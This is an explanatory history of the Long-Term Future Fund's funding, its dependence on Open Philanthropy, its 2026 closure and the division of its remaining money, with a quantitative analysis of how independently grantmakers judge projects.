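Effective Ventures reported that, for the year to June 2024, EA Funds wanted to attract more small donors, as well as people who closely shared its aims and could give between $80,000 and $5 million a year. A few people near the top of that range could have replaced all of Open Philanthropy's support.

The LTFF's managers quietly opened the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, at the end of 2023. They wanted a fund that supporters could happily recommend to a friend in the technology industry who worried about AI but had no interest in effective altruism or the far future. ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) describes three areas of work: technical AI safety research, AI policy, and training new people for both. Unlike the LTFF, the fund would not support work on other dangers such as pandemics.

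ARM Fund had a narrower purpose than the LTFF but roughly the same staff. The staff expected, but did not promise, that the two teams would become more distinct within months. In March 2026 the fund still used the LTFF's past grants, including the one for David Krueger's group, on its website to show donors what the team could do. On its *Grants* page, more than two years after the launch, the fund said that detailed announcements of its own grants would appear "soon". It is unclear how much money the fund raised.

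The ARM Fund told donors that their gifts would probably free up some of the LTFF's money, because some people would apply to both funds. If a researcher asked each fund for $50,000 and the ARM Fund paid, the LTFF could spend its $50,000 on something else, perhaps a biosecurity project that the ARM Fund's donor would never have chosen. The LTFF therefore gained indirectly from donors it could not easily have reached under its own name. Applicants benefited less, because they had another source of money but, while the teams overlapped, not a separate set of evaluators.

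### Who paid the staff

In January 2025, Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $602,000 in two grants, which it said were mainly for the salaries of operations and grant logistics staff. EA Funds staff had estimated running costs at $700,000 to $800,000 a year, so the money would have covered nine or ten months.

This left the LTFF dependent on Open Philanthropy for its operating costs, but Open Philanthropy could no longer shrink the fund's grantmaking by offering less money for regranting. If Open Philanthropy had stopped paying for operations, the LTFF could have had millions of dollars in the bank but nobody to check grants, write contracts or send payments. Using donations for this work would have broken a promise by Caleb and colleagues that money raised for each fund would go only to grants.

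Caleb and colleagues wanted other donors to pay a larger share of the running costs, and asked interested donors to get in touch. By April 2025 they had made some progress, mostly for the Animal Welfare Fund. They expected Open Philanthropy to keep contributing through its support for CEA, which was about to take over EA Funds. They did not expect Open Philanthropy to restrict grants in return.

This bill was far smaller than the LTFF's grants budget, and a few wealthy donors could have taken it over, but the money was harder to ask for. Someone who gives $100,000 for AI safety research can point to the researchers it supported, while the same amount spent on accountants and lawyers helps every grant a little, so the donor can't point to any particular one.

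### No full-time chair, and a new home

EA Funds began looking for a full-time chair for the LTFF in 2023, before Asya Bergal left. By spring 2024 it had stopped considering new applications for the role, and Caleb Parikh was interim chair while also running EA Funds. The search evidently failed, because the LTFF still had no full-time chair in February 2026. *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar, described the fund as in "maintenance mode pending leadership hires". They planned to relaunch it with a new name and scope once they had found someone to lead it.

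The LTFF's fundraising suffered too, and the extra effort after the 2023 appeal did not last. Zach and Oscar acknowledged that EA Funds had been doing "minimal public fundraising". Loic Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, concluded within a few months that it had put too little effort into fundraising and communication, and that some applicants had waited too long for decisions. He thought part-time managers could be very helpful but could not also develop a strategy, win donors' trust and seek out good projects.

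Changing legal host took up much of the remaining time. In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations and then wind down the charity. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy left the board in March 2024, ending a staff tie that had remained after the 2023 separation. Several projects moved out during 2024. EA Funds found this harder because it made legally complicated grants in many countries and had only two full-time employees. Caleb and colleagues thought EA Funds was most likely to survive as part of CEA, which was building its own legal, financial and operations teams.

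The two organisations merged on 1 July 2025, but CEA had not yet left Effective Ventures. The LTFF therefore came under new management but kept the same legal host. In February 2026 CEA still hoped to become independent in the first half of that year or soon after.

Because of the move, Effective Ventures and CEA processed no new grant recommendations in June and July 2025, and anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until at least August. This weakened one of the LTFF's main selling points, its year-round application form.

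The merger also created a new problem for the fund's independence. Caleb and colleagues accepted that grantmakers inside CEA might favour CEA's interests, and that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money. This mostly concerned the EAIF, which funded the same kinds of community work as CEA. The LTFF had a different reason to worry, because CEA had hosted it before and in 2019 had refused to approve two of its more unusual grants.

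### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and would not enter new areas for the time being. The areas it was leaving accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and less than 10% of the money in any one field. It had already told the organisations directly affected. It apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

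Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, passed on the news in a post also called *An update from Good Ventures*. He apologised for not anticipating the change. He said that Dustin Moskovitz gave more than anyone else to the causes and organisations Berger liked best, and would continue to do so after the change. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its total giving through Open Philanthropy.

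A small share of a very large budget can be most of the money in a small field. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* says that Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Another funder agreed to support its insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The writer was less sure but thought that Rethink Priorities had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience (whether computer systems could have feelings).

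Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who ran Lightcone Infrastructure, thought the restrictions went further than the official list. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast in which he said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. A project's risk of embarrassment now had to be obviously low, he said, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures often enough to argue for exceptions.

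The hosts invited Open Philanthropy to record an episode of its own. It instead sent a written response, which they read out at the end. TimothyTelleenLawton warned listeners that the discussion was "pretty one sided". Moskovitz had argued with Habryka earlier in comments on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Moskovitz later deleted his account, so his comments no longer carry his name. One reader, Yarrow Bouchard, found an exchange between the two men almost impossible to follow because both assumed so much background.

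Habryka was well placed to notice such a change, but he was not neutral. Lightcone had received $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and it served the rationalist community, which people at the LTFF believed Good Ventures no longer wanted to support. The published percentages cannot settle the matter, because totals of withdrawn funding would leave out any good project that a programme officer decided was too awkward to propose.

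Open Philanthropy's statements support a weaker version of his claim. In a review of 2024, published in March 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote that its money increasingly came from partners with different "preferences and limitations", so its grants across causes were a less reliable guide than before to what its leaders would recommend without constraints. This mainly referred to its work with new donors, who supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Good Ventures supplied nearly all the rest, so Good Ventures' limits mattered most.

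If Habryka's dates are right and Moskovitz became more cautious in mid-2023, Open Philanthropy had a stronger reason to distance itself from a fund willing to back controversial projects. Nobody involved in that year's separation gave this as the reason, although one of its stated aims was to protect each organisation from the other's mistakes.

### The case for a fund that would pay for what others dropped

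Zhang made a new case for the LTFF in late 2024, during a week when charities explained on the EA Forum what they would do with extra donations. He argued that somebody had to fund early-career researchers outside the big AI companies, help people move into the field, and support strange but promising projects quickly. He said no other organisation did all of this on a reasonable scale, so donors should support the LTFF until one did. When he joined in January 2022, there had been serious talk of closing the fund and handing its work to others, but most of the proposed replacements never appeared.

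Zhang also wanted the LTFF to be a counterweight to AI companies, which employed a large share of the people working on technical safety. Someone who hopes for a job at one of these companies may hesitate to criticise it. He thought most other large funders had conflicts of interest, because their donors had invested in AI companies or their staff were friendly with the companies' leaders.

Zhang discussed much smaller sums than the $1 million a month in the 2023 appeal. He now said the fund needed well over $1 million a year, which he called arguably the least it could usefully run on. At about $100,000 per person per year, $1 million would pay for ten person-years of work. If the fund divided it evenly, it could support five to ten people in training and two to five established researchers. Zhang was arguing for a minimum and would have welcomed much more, but the change suggests that expectations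 had fallen considerably.

Part of his argument followed from Good Ventures' announcement. He wrote that a well-funded LTFF could take over some of the work when a funder left an area for reasons unrelated to how much good it did. The fund was already adjusting to what others paid for. Zhang and colleagues had reported that it was raising its standards for funding mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, because other funders and employers had become more interested in the field.

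A reader who gave to the LTFF by default asked whether it should go further by leaving early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrating on work that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. This would have made the LTFF's contribution much clearer. More than two-thirds of each group at MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, usually applied to the LTFF for money to continue. Open Philanthropy funded MATS, so when the LTFF supported its graduates, it was often paying for the next step in careers that Open Philanthropy had already helped to start.

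The funding gap in technical research was also beginning to close. Zhang had complained that Open Philanthropy spent little on technical AI safety compared with its other work on catastrophic risks. A few months later, Open Philanthropy largely agreed. It had committed about $50 million to technical AI safety projects in 2024, thought this had been too slow, and planned to award at least another $40 million within months. That was more than three times what the LTFF had paid out in its biggest year, although people applying for small grants, such as $20,000, still had no guarantee of an answer.

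### The grants that Good Ventures might refuse

Another reader asked for examples of grants that the LTFF would make and Open Philanthropy would avoid because of bad publicity. Someone from the LTFF's side offered eight guesses, and said the fund would "definitely consider" all of them:

- a grant to Manifold Markets, a prediction website whose conferences had hosted some right-leaning intellectuals
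- support for the philosopher Nick Bostrom to continue the kind of research he had done at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute
- a right-leaning think tank working on AI
- building up the rationalist community
- research on digital sentience
- programmes for high-school students, such as the Atlas Fellowship
- campaigns to pause or stop AI development
- copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* for promising readers

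Another commenter thought the list matched what Good Ventures would no longer fund, with one exception. Open Philanthropy had supported Atlas in the past and was still funding Non-trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy's interests had changed drastically in the previous year or two. That explains Atlas but not the continued funding of Non-trivial, so Good Ventures had probably not ruled out programmes for teenagers in general.

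The LTFF's record only weakly supports the list. The fund supported the Center for Applied Rationality in 2018, but Nick Beckstead chose that grant while he worked at Open Philanthropy, so it is weak evidence of how the two funders differed. In 2019, CEA blocked two grants, including the one for copies of the Harry Potter story. None of the six grants that Zhang and colleagues described in detail on the fund's website in 2024 fits any of the eight categories. Parikh, the interim chair, had argued publicly that the field was spending too little on AI consciousness, which is close to digital sentience, but this doesn't show that the fund made grants in that area.

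The public record could easily omit some of these grants. Of the 141 recipients in the report to March 2024, 25 asked the fund to hide their names and another 13, who received $529,819 in total, asked it to publish nothing about their grants. People with controversial projects had more reason than most to ask for such privacy. So although the list is good evidence of what the LTFF's managers were willing to consider, it doesn't reliably show what they funded.

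In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would again consider Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term prospects, case by case. These changes reopened at least part of three items on the list, including the kind of research Bostrom did. The LTFF had therefore had about 16 months to become the obvious place to apply for such work. It had no full-time chair during that time and paid no new grants for two of those months.

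The Animal Welfare Fund, also part of EA Funds, did better with a similar opportunity. Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, both priorities for that fund. The fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, according to Zach and Oscar. They credited its full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, and hoped the LTFF would grow in the same way once it had a full-time chair. The comparison isn't perfect, because the largest funder of animal charities had just stopped funding whole areas of work, while donors worried about AI could see Open Philanthropy spending more in that area.

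## 2026: the fund closes and its remaining money is divided

CEA found a full-time leader for its AI grantmaking in 2026 but put him in charge of a new fund instead of the LTFF. On 11 August, Caleb Parikh announced that the LTFF's managers were stepping back and closing the fund. Lowe Lundin announced its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in the same minute, according to the posting times in EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

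### Why the managers stepped back

Parikh explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He was speaking for himself and warned that other managers might disagree with parts of it.

One reason was that other funders had entered the field, which made it easier for the LTFF's managers to leave. Few others funded AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 several grantmakers were running large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers, and funders were working out how to use billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. In late 2024 Zhang had asked donors to support the LTFF until somebody else did its work on a reasonable scale. Parikh's account suggests that this had begun to happen. But Lundin's team thought many institutions still did not make first grants of around $25,000, and Parikh himself wanted the open application form to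 continue somewhere.

Parikh and his colleagues also had other work that seemed more useful to them. His main example was Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka had just started to help donors choose grants together.

They also disagreed with CEA about who should make grants. The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. Parikh thought full-time grantmakers lost touch with that work, rarely knew any area deeply, and found it hard to back unfashionable ideas or change course. Loic Watine, the director of EA Funds, had come to doubt that part-time managers were enough. Parikh accepted that small grants inside CEA went better with dedicated staff, but he didn't think a shortage of people to read applications was the main obstacle to spending billions well.

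Parikh's last reason was that CEA's limits as legal host had begun to affect which grants he would consider. Most of the LTFF's grants caused no difficulty, but many of the ones that excited him most took disproportionate time or risked embarrassing CEA and effective altruism. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable and described his objection as a matter of preference.

Parikh did not mention a shortage of money or dependence on Open Philanthropy. It is plausible that neither was a reason for the closure, because the fund had about $3.7 million left and Open Philanthropy had not paid for the fund's grants since the match. Uncertainty about money may still have contributed indirectly by making it harder to find a full-time chair.

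In February, CEA had planned to relaunch the LTFF with a new name and scope. Parikh also argued against keeping the name and replacing the team. He thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team using the old name would start with a reputation it hadn't earned.

### The last $3.7 million

The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million, and gave the remaining $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. They planned to spend most of their share through the first round of Lightcone Commons. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) listed the LTFF's contribution to that round as about $2 million, which would leave about $800,000 for applications the LTFF had already received.

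| Destination | Approximate amount | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons, first round | $2.0 million | LTFF managers |
| Existing LTFF applications | $0.8 million | LTFF managers |
| Transformative AI Fund | $0.9 million | Lundin's team |

Parikh wanted to avoid a rush to empty the account, which could have forced the managers to lower their funding bar. Through the Commons, the managers could choose from a large pool of other applications. With applicants' permission, they also transferred almost all of the LTFF's own applications there, so people did not have to apply again.

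The $0.9 million gift is harder to reconcile with Parikh's reason for closing the fund. He believed that donors had trusted the managers personally, yet this money went to people those donors had not chosen, for a narrower set of causes. One argument for the gift is that a new fund with no money would have had to raise some before it could promise any grants. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* treats the gift as a good sign about the new fund, since the old fund's managers could have spent the money themselves.

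### How Lightcone Commons divides money

The Commons uses a version of the S-Process, or "Simulation Process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), which guided Jaan Tallinn's awards to the LTFF in 2021. Habryka's company, Lightcone Infrastructure, had helped develop the software.

Applicants answer four questions, about their plans, their use of the money, the people involved and practical details. Lightcone's staff then give each application ratings of one to five stars and label it by subject.

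Next, each evaluator decides how they would spend the money if they were the round's only funder. They might fund only Project Alpha until they judge that another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for Project Beta, then fund both until a dollar for Project Gamma would do as much good. Evaluators can include projects that never applied.

Funders make similar lists, but theirs can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might follow one evaluator's advice for the first million dollars and split the next million between two evaluators. A funder with strong opinions can ignore the evaluators and choose every project personally.

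The software then splits each project's cost among the funders that want to support it, in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose the LTFF has $2 million and another funder has $5 million. The LTFF would give a project up to $100,000, and the other funder would give it up to $70,000. They split the first $70,000, so the LTFF pays $20,000 and the other funder pays $50,000. The LTFF then pays the last $30,000 alone. If the other funder had not wanted to support the project, the LTFF would have paid the full $100,000.

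Finally, every funder sees the proposed grants and can change their budget or list, and all the others can respond to any change. The round ends when everyone approves. Funders then have two months to send the money, and Habryka bars any who don't from future rounds.

Sharing costs is meant to stop funders from waiting for one another. Lightcone Commons explains on its website that donors to charity usually want to give last, so that others pay for the popular projects and they can save their own money for projects only they like. The LTFF's donors had faced the same problem under Open Philanthropy's fixed grants. Under the Commons' rule, a funder who admits to liking a popular project pays only a share of its cost. A funder could still hide that interest to save money, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and an evaluator in the first round, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he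 thought others would notice.

The method supports the LTFF's unusual choices less than Open Philanthropy's match did, since the match paid out regardless of which projects the LTFF picked. On the Commons, the LTFF gets help only with projects that other funders, or the evaluators they follow, also want.

### The first round's funders and evaluators

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune backed Open Philanthropy, planned to give about $5 million in the first round, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave the same amount. Two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them. The LTFF and its sister, the ARM Fund, each planned to give about $2 million, and two individuals planned to give about $300,000 together.

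These plans add up to about $24.3 million, and the LTFF's share is 8%. Funders other than Tallinn account for $14.3 million, or $9.3 million without Moskovitz. The smaller sum would have been too little to unlock Tallinn's money unless the anonymous donors gave more than their minimum. So although the LTFF no longer received grants from Open Philanthropy, it spent much of its final balance in a round that probably needed Moskovitz's money to reach its planned size.

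Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the two largest funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, both have a lot of their wealth tied up in AI. If so, a crash in the industry would hit both at once.

Moskovitz's participation is surprising given his public arguments with Habryka. The Commons lets funders restrict their own money however they like, but they can't block anyone else's grants. Moskovitz could therefore refuse to pay for a controversial project without stopping the LTFF from supporting it.

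Parikh and Habryka were two of the seven evaluators confirmed at the launch. The seven also included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which had received the LTFF's largest grant in 2018. None of the seven was listed as working for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Habryka was helping to direct the LTFF's money through a platform run by his own company, Lightcone. Lightcone normally charges funders 3% and pays evaluators another 2%, which would have come to about $100,000 on $2 million, but it waived both fees for the LTFF. A reader of Parikh's announcement welcomed the waiver but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Other funders and evaluators can normally see each evaluator's ranking, which is some protection against favoritism, but the public cannot.

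Applicants may also get a less thorough reading than the LTFF's form had promised. Mowshowitz had recently evaluated more than 200 applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in a process that was supposed to take about 30 hours. He often spent much longer and still thought the process was breaking down. The Commons solves this by letting evaluators skip applications, and Mowshowitz planned to ignore most of those outside his main interests. Lightcone's staff could therefore be the only people who read an unusual project's application. One reader asked Habryka whether the staff's own preferences would steer the money.

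Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Habryka aimed to announce recommendations by 23 October. Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants and published a report on them. Habryka planned further rounds every three months, with monthly rounds possible in 2027. For projects that can't wait, a funder can give a trusted person a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of the round's grant refills the budget.

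### The Transformative AI Fund

Like the LTFF, Lundin's fund makes small, early grants, typically between $10,000 and $150,000. Most go to AI safety and governance, and a minority go to neglected subjects such as digital sentience. The fund supports work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved.

Lundin previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and led Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors. At the launch, EA Funds was hiring a full-time associate to work with him, mostly on grants, and was close to hiring someone to run operations across all its funds. The new fund would then have slightly more labour for grantmaking than the 1.5 full-time posts one LTFF manager estimated in 2023, but far fewer people doing it. Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

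At the launch, EA Funds announced only one large contribution, the LTFF's $0.9 million, which it rounded to $1 million. The $0.9 million would pay for about 21 grants at the LTFF's average of about $43,000. Lundin is looking for donors of all sizes and thinks the fund could use several times as much. He expects money for AI safety to grow faster than the number of organisations able to spend it, so he wants to help new ones start early.

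EA Funds does not appear to have said who pays the new fund's salaries and other operating costs. The *Transformative AI Fund* page on Every.org, a donation website, names Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc (CEA) as the fund's host. Coefficient Giving probably pays part of these costs through its support for CEA, if the arrangement that Parikh and his colleagues expected in 2025 has continued. CEA's limits as a host had frustrated Parikh, although he said that CEA and EA Funds were working on easier procedures for complicated grants.

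Donors have little to judge the new fund by so far. Lundin promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by them. Giving What We Can accepts donations for the fund but does not yet recommend it, because its 2023 evaluation of the LTFF covered different managers. Giving What We Can will most likely evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

### Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's lifetime grants

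By the time it closed, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Open Philanthropy probably paid for about a quarter of that.

The central estimate is $8.3 million, or 24% of $35 million. It is the sum of the $3.5 million match and $4.8 million for 2022, which is 40% of the $12 million the fund paid out that year. EA Funds reported the 40% figure, but applying it to the fund's payouts is an assumption, as is counting the whole match as grants.

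| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting money for 2022 | $3.9 million | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| LTFF's part of the May 2023 award | $0 | $0 | $3.4 million |
| Match | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Total from Open Philanthropy | $7.4 million | $8.3 million | $11.7 million |
| LTFF's lifetime grants | $38.9 million | $35.0 million | $35.0 million |
| Open Philanthropy's share | 19% | 24% | 33% |

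The central estimate leaves out the joint award of May 2023 because the LTFF's part of it is unknown. The LTFF must have received some of the money, and if it received half, the share would rise to 29%.

The $35 million may also be too low if it leaves out grants that recipients asked the fund not to publish. Those made up about 10% of the money paid out between May 2023 and March 2024. If that rate held throughout the fund's life, the true total would be about $39 million. With both corrections, the share is 26%.

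Open Philanthropy might also have given money earlier than the public listings show. EA Funds' *December 2021* reported two large grants at the end of that year and predicted that the LTFF would have to rely mainly on larger funders. One of the grants was probably Tallinn's $1.417 million. If the other came from Open Philanthropy and was separate from the award listed in February 2022, Open Philanthropy's share would be higher.

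Tallinn's two awards in 2021 equal about 6% of the LTFF's lifetime grants, so even the low estimate of Open Philanthropy's support is much larger than his known support. These figures exclude operating costs, for which Open Philanthropy gave at least $1.3 million to EA Funds as a whole.

Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's grant money varied widely around the lifetime average. Nearly all of the money it gave the fund paid for grants made between January 2022 and March 2024. The LTFF paid out roughly $20 million in that period, and Open Philanthropy supplied between 40% and 50% of it. Before and after, it supplied little or nothing for grants.

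## Did the fund judge differently from Open Philanthropy?

Open Philanthropy could influence the LTFF's choices even in years when it paid for none of the grants. A backer can shape a fund's judgement through its choice of which fund to support, the managers' fear of losing that support, shared staff, or shared views and contacts. New donors can free a fund from the old backer's preferences and the fear of displeasing it, but they do much less to change who works there, what those people believe and whom they know.

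### How a backer shapes a fund

A large funder can influence which projects get small grants without commenting on any application. If it compares ten small funds and supports the two whose past grants it likes best, those two grow and the other eight don't, so after a few years it would roughly agree with most of the small grants in the field. Something like this may have helped the LTFF, since Claire Zabel said that Open Philanthropy had often liked the projects the LTFF supported. When the donors change, the new ones gain this influence, because they also pick funds that suit them.

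A fund that fears losing its funding may turn down a good project because it expects its backer to object, even if the backer has never threatened anything. Replacing that backer with another donor who supplies 40% of the budget can recreate the problem. Ten donors who supply 4% each are safer, unless all ten would object to the same grant. Some LTFF managers also worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, and changing the LTFF's donors would not have made those organisations' funding more secure. The fund's operations staff were in a similar position in 2025, when Open Philanthropy was still helping to pay their salaries.

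Shared staff bring the backer's habits and knowledge to a fund, and this influence ends when they leave, whoever is paying for the grants. At the LTFF, the fixed grants ended in August 2023, and Asya Bergal planned to step down as chair that October. Either event could explain a later change in the fund's decisions, so it would be hard to tell whether the backer's money or the shared staff had mattered more.

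Shared views and contacts are the hardest to change. Two grantmakers who have read the same essays and ask the same people about applicants will often make the same decision, even if they have no donors or colleagues in common. A fund that wants to avoid this has to recruit managers and applicants from other circles.

### What a second opinion is worth

How much a second funder helps good projects depends on whether it judges them independently of the first. Suppose each of two funders has a 50% chance of rejecting a certain good project. If they decide independently, there is a 25% chance that both reject it, so the second funder raises the project's chance of support from 50% to 75%.

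Funders with similar views tend to reject the same projects. The correlation between two funders' decisions, ρ, is 0 if they decide independently and 1 if they always agree. If each has a 50% chance of rejecting a project, the probability that both reject it is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. At ρ = 0.8 that is 0.45, so adding the second funder raises the project's chance of support only from 50% to 55%.

The same reasoning applies to a bad project that each funder rejects 90% of the time. In general, if each funder rejects a project with probability r, adding the second funder raises the chance of support by

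r(1 − r)(1 − ρ).

| | Chance that a good project gets money | Chance that a bad project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 50% | 10% |
| Two funders, ρ = 0.8 | 55% | 11.8% |
| Two funders, ρ = 0.5 | 62.5% | 14.5% |
| Two funders, ρ = 0 | 75% | 19% |

If applicants include equal numbers of good and bad projects, an independent second funder adds 25 good grants for every 9 bad ones. A lower correlation produces more extra grants but leaves this ratio unchanged, as long as the correlation is the same for both kinds of project. So independence is valuable if the extra grants do more good than harm overall. If an average bad project does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as an average good project does good, a second funder makes things worse, and a fully independent one does the most harm.

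The quality of a funder's grants also depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose there are 100 good projects and 300 bad ones, and two equally skilled funders judge them independently, each supporting half of the good projects and a tenth of the bad ones it considers. The first would support 50 good projects and 30 bad ones. The second would then add 25 good and 27 bad, a worse mix because the first has already funded many of the good projects.

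This is a form of adverse selection, because projects still looking for money are more likely to be ones that somebody has rejected for a good reason. Zhang had written about examples in the LTFF's field, most of them from his own work at the fund. At the September 2023 question session, he pointed out that other grantmakers or private donors had later funded many of these projects.

More funders make the problem worse. With four independent funders, the good project in the example has a 94% chance of support and the bad one 34%. The fourth funder raises the good project's chance by about 6 percentage points and the bad project's by about 7. The LTFF's field already had several other funders by 2023, so a comparison with Open Philanthropy alone probably exaggerates what the LTFF added.

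The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. If each acts on their own estimate of the consequences, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and that person has often made the biggest mistake. Nine funders might refuse to pay for publishing a dangerous biological method, but the method still becomes public if a tenth agrees.

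In their 2023 appeal, Linch and Parikh said the funds had to keep this curse in mind when trying to identify harmful projects. They also warned donors that the LTFF had less control over its grantees than the director of a medium-sized organisation has over employees, so it might be less able to stop a grantee from sharing dangerous information or damaging the reputation of effective altruism. They considered this a structural weakness and did not expect to fix it.

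A funder can avoid the curse by refusing whatever other funders refuse, but then it gives up its independence. It also risks an information cascade, in which people copy earlier decisions until many rejections reflect only one person's judgement. A better approach is for funders to share warnings about harm but judge the likely benefits independently. If the two funders' decisions were uncorrelated on good projects and had a correlation of 0.8 on bad ones, the second funder would raise a good project's chance of support by 25 percentage points and a bad one's by less than 2.

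Zhang came close to this by forming his own view of a project's value. But he checked less carefully for reputational risks when Open Philanthropy had already funded a project, so both funders could miss the same risk.

The curse probably mattered little for most LTFF grants. If a student spends four months studying AI safety and achieves nothing, the main loss is the student's time and the donors' money. In 2021 Bergal, posting as abergal, worried about a less obvious harm, that weak research could make a young field look amateurish and put off capable people. She mentioned cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, as a field that had never won scientific respect. But she doubted that most of the weak work the fund might support could do that much damage.

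A second funder is also of little use to applicants if it doesn't answer in time. Ryan Carey, a reader at Zhang's session, thought the LTFF's delays were so bad that people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy "should be looking elsewhere". Zhang called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other funders, and doubted that the LTFF was slower.

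### Different applicants

In 2021 a reader asked whether donors should give to the LTFF or enter a donor lottery, in which people pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it all goes. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, answered that a winner could do better than the LTFF's managers by knowing about opportunities they had missed, or perhaps by having a significantly different worldview. The LTFF could improve on Open Philanthropy's choices in the same two ways. The evidence that it saw different projects is much stronger than the evidence that it had a different worldview.

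Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. She was answering a reader who had asked why Open Philanthropy did not simply fund the excellent projects that the LTFF couldn't afford. She was speaking for herself, but she chaired the LTFF and worked at Open Philanthropy, so she was well placed to know.

If the same 10% held for the 263 grants the LTFF made in the year to March 2023, about 26 went to people who had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Only those 26 could show the two funders disagreeing about the same applicant, and Open Philanthropy may have approved many of them. Nobody knows what Open Philanthropy would have decided about the other 237 or so.

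The overlap was low partly because many applicants had nowhere else to apply. Bergal guessed that the LTFF's best opportunities were mostly in research on AI safety itself, and Open Philanthropy had no open application form for such work then. Open Philanthropy found researchers through other channels and might still have funded some of the LTFF's applicants that way. Bergal warned readers not to conclude that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it, since the grantmakers there had so little time.

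Oliver Habryka guessed that if most of the LTFF's grantees applied to Open Philanthropy instead, many would wait for months or quickly hear that it had no time to evaluate them and that they should try a funder like the LTFF. He thought Open Philanthropy might approve a small fraction. If he was right, many of its refusals would not have reflected the quality of the projects.

Zhang thought the two funders made roughly the same number of grants on long-term risks, but that Open Philanthropy's were 10 to 20 times as large. The average LTFF grant was $34,600, which implies an average of about $350,000 to $690,000 at Open Philanthropy. This is consistent with Habryka's earlier statement that Open Philanthropy very rarely gave less than about $300,000. Open Philanthropy might therefore have passed over a small project for its size alone.

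Bergal, an Open Philanthropy employee, reviewed most of the LTFF's applications as its chair. She was acting for the LTFF, and she may have deferred to the manager who had read each one in full. Even so, most of the grants the fund approved in those years must have seemed at least reasonable to one Open Philanthropy grantmaker. This and Zabel's favourable view of the fund's record suggest that Open Philanthropy would have liked many of the LTFF's grants if it had found them and had time to consider them.

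### Disagreements among the managers

Bergal told a critic in April 2021 that the LTFF supported somewhat different perspectives. She wrote that the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different views and gave a lot of weight to a single manager's strong enthusiasm. It had made many grants that at least one manager would have rejected.

The scoring system made this possible. In early 2023 the fund used a threshold of 2.5, so a project with scores of 5 and 1 would pass with an average of 3, while a project with two scores of 2 would fail. A fund that required every manager to approve would have made safer, more conventional choices.

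According to Zhang, the managers disagreed about how much the risks of a project mattered when it might do a lot of good. One manager might believe that a line of research could prevent a catastrophe while another thought it useless. They also disagreed about how much to pay, and about how far to trust an applicant's past success or endorsements when nobody found the proposal itself convincing. Daniel Eth noticed more disagreement about policy work, outreach and forecasting than about technical research, because it was harder to trace how those projects would reduce risk. Habryka often disagreed with others about projects meant to help people think and reason better.

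None of this shows how much the LTFF's judgment differed from Open Philanthropy's. When an enthusiastic manager won an argument, Open Philanthropy may have agreed with that manager. The arguments had also become less common by September 2023, when Habryka said the managers had been too busy for much discussion in recent months, though Parikh recalled several substantial disagreements about AI safety grants. Most applications got only one full reading, so a manager with unusual tastes could more easily get an unusual project approved, as long as the chair didn't object, but managers were also less likely to hear about their mistakes.

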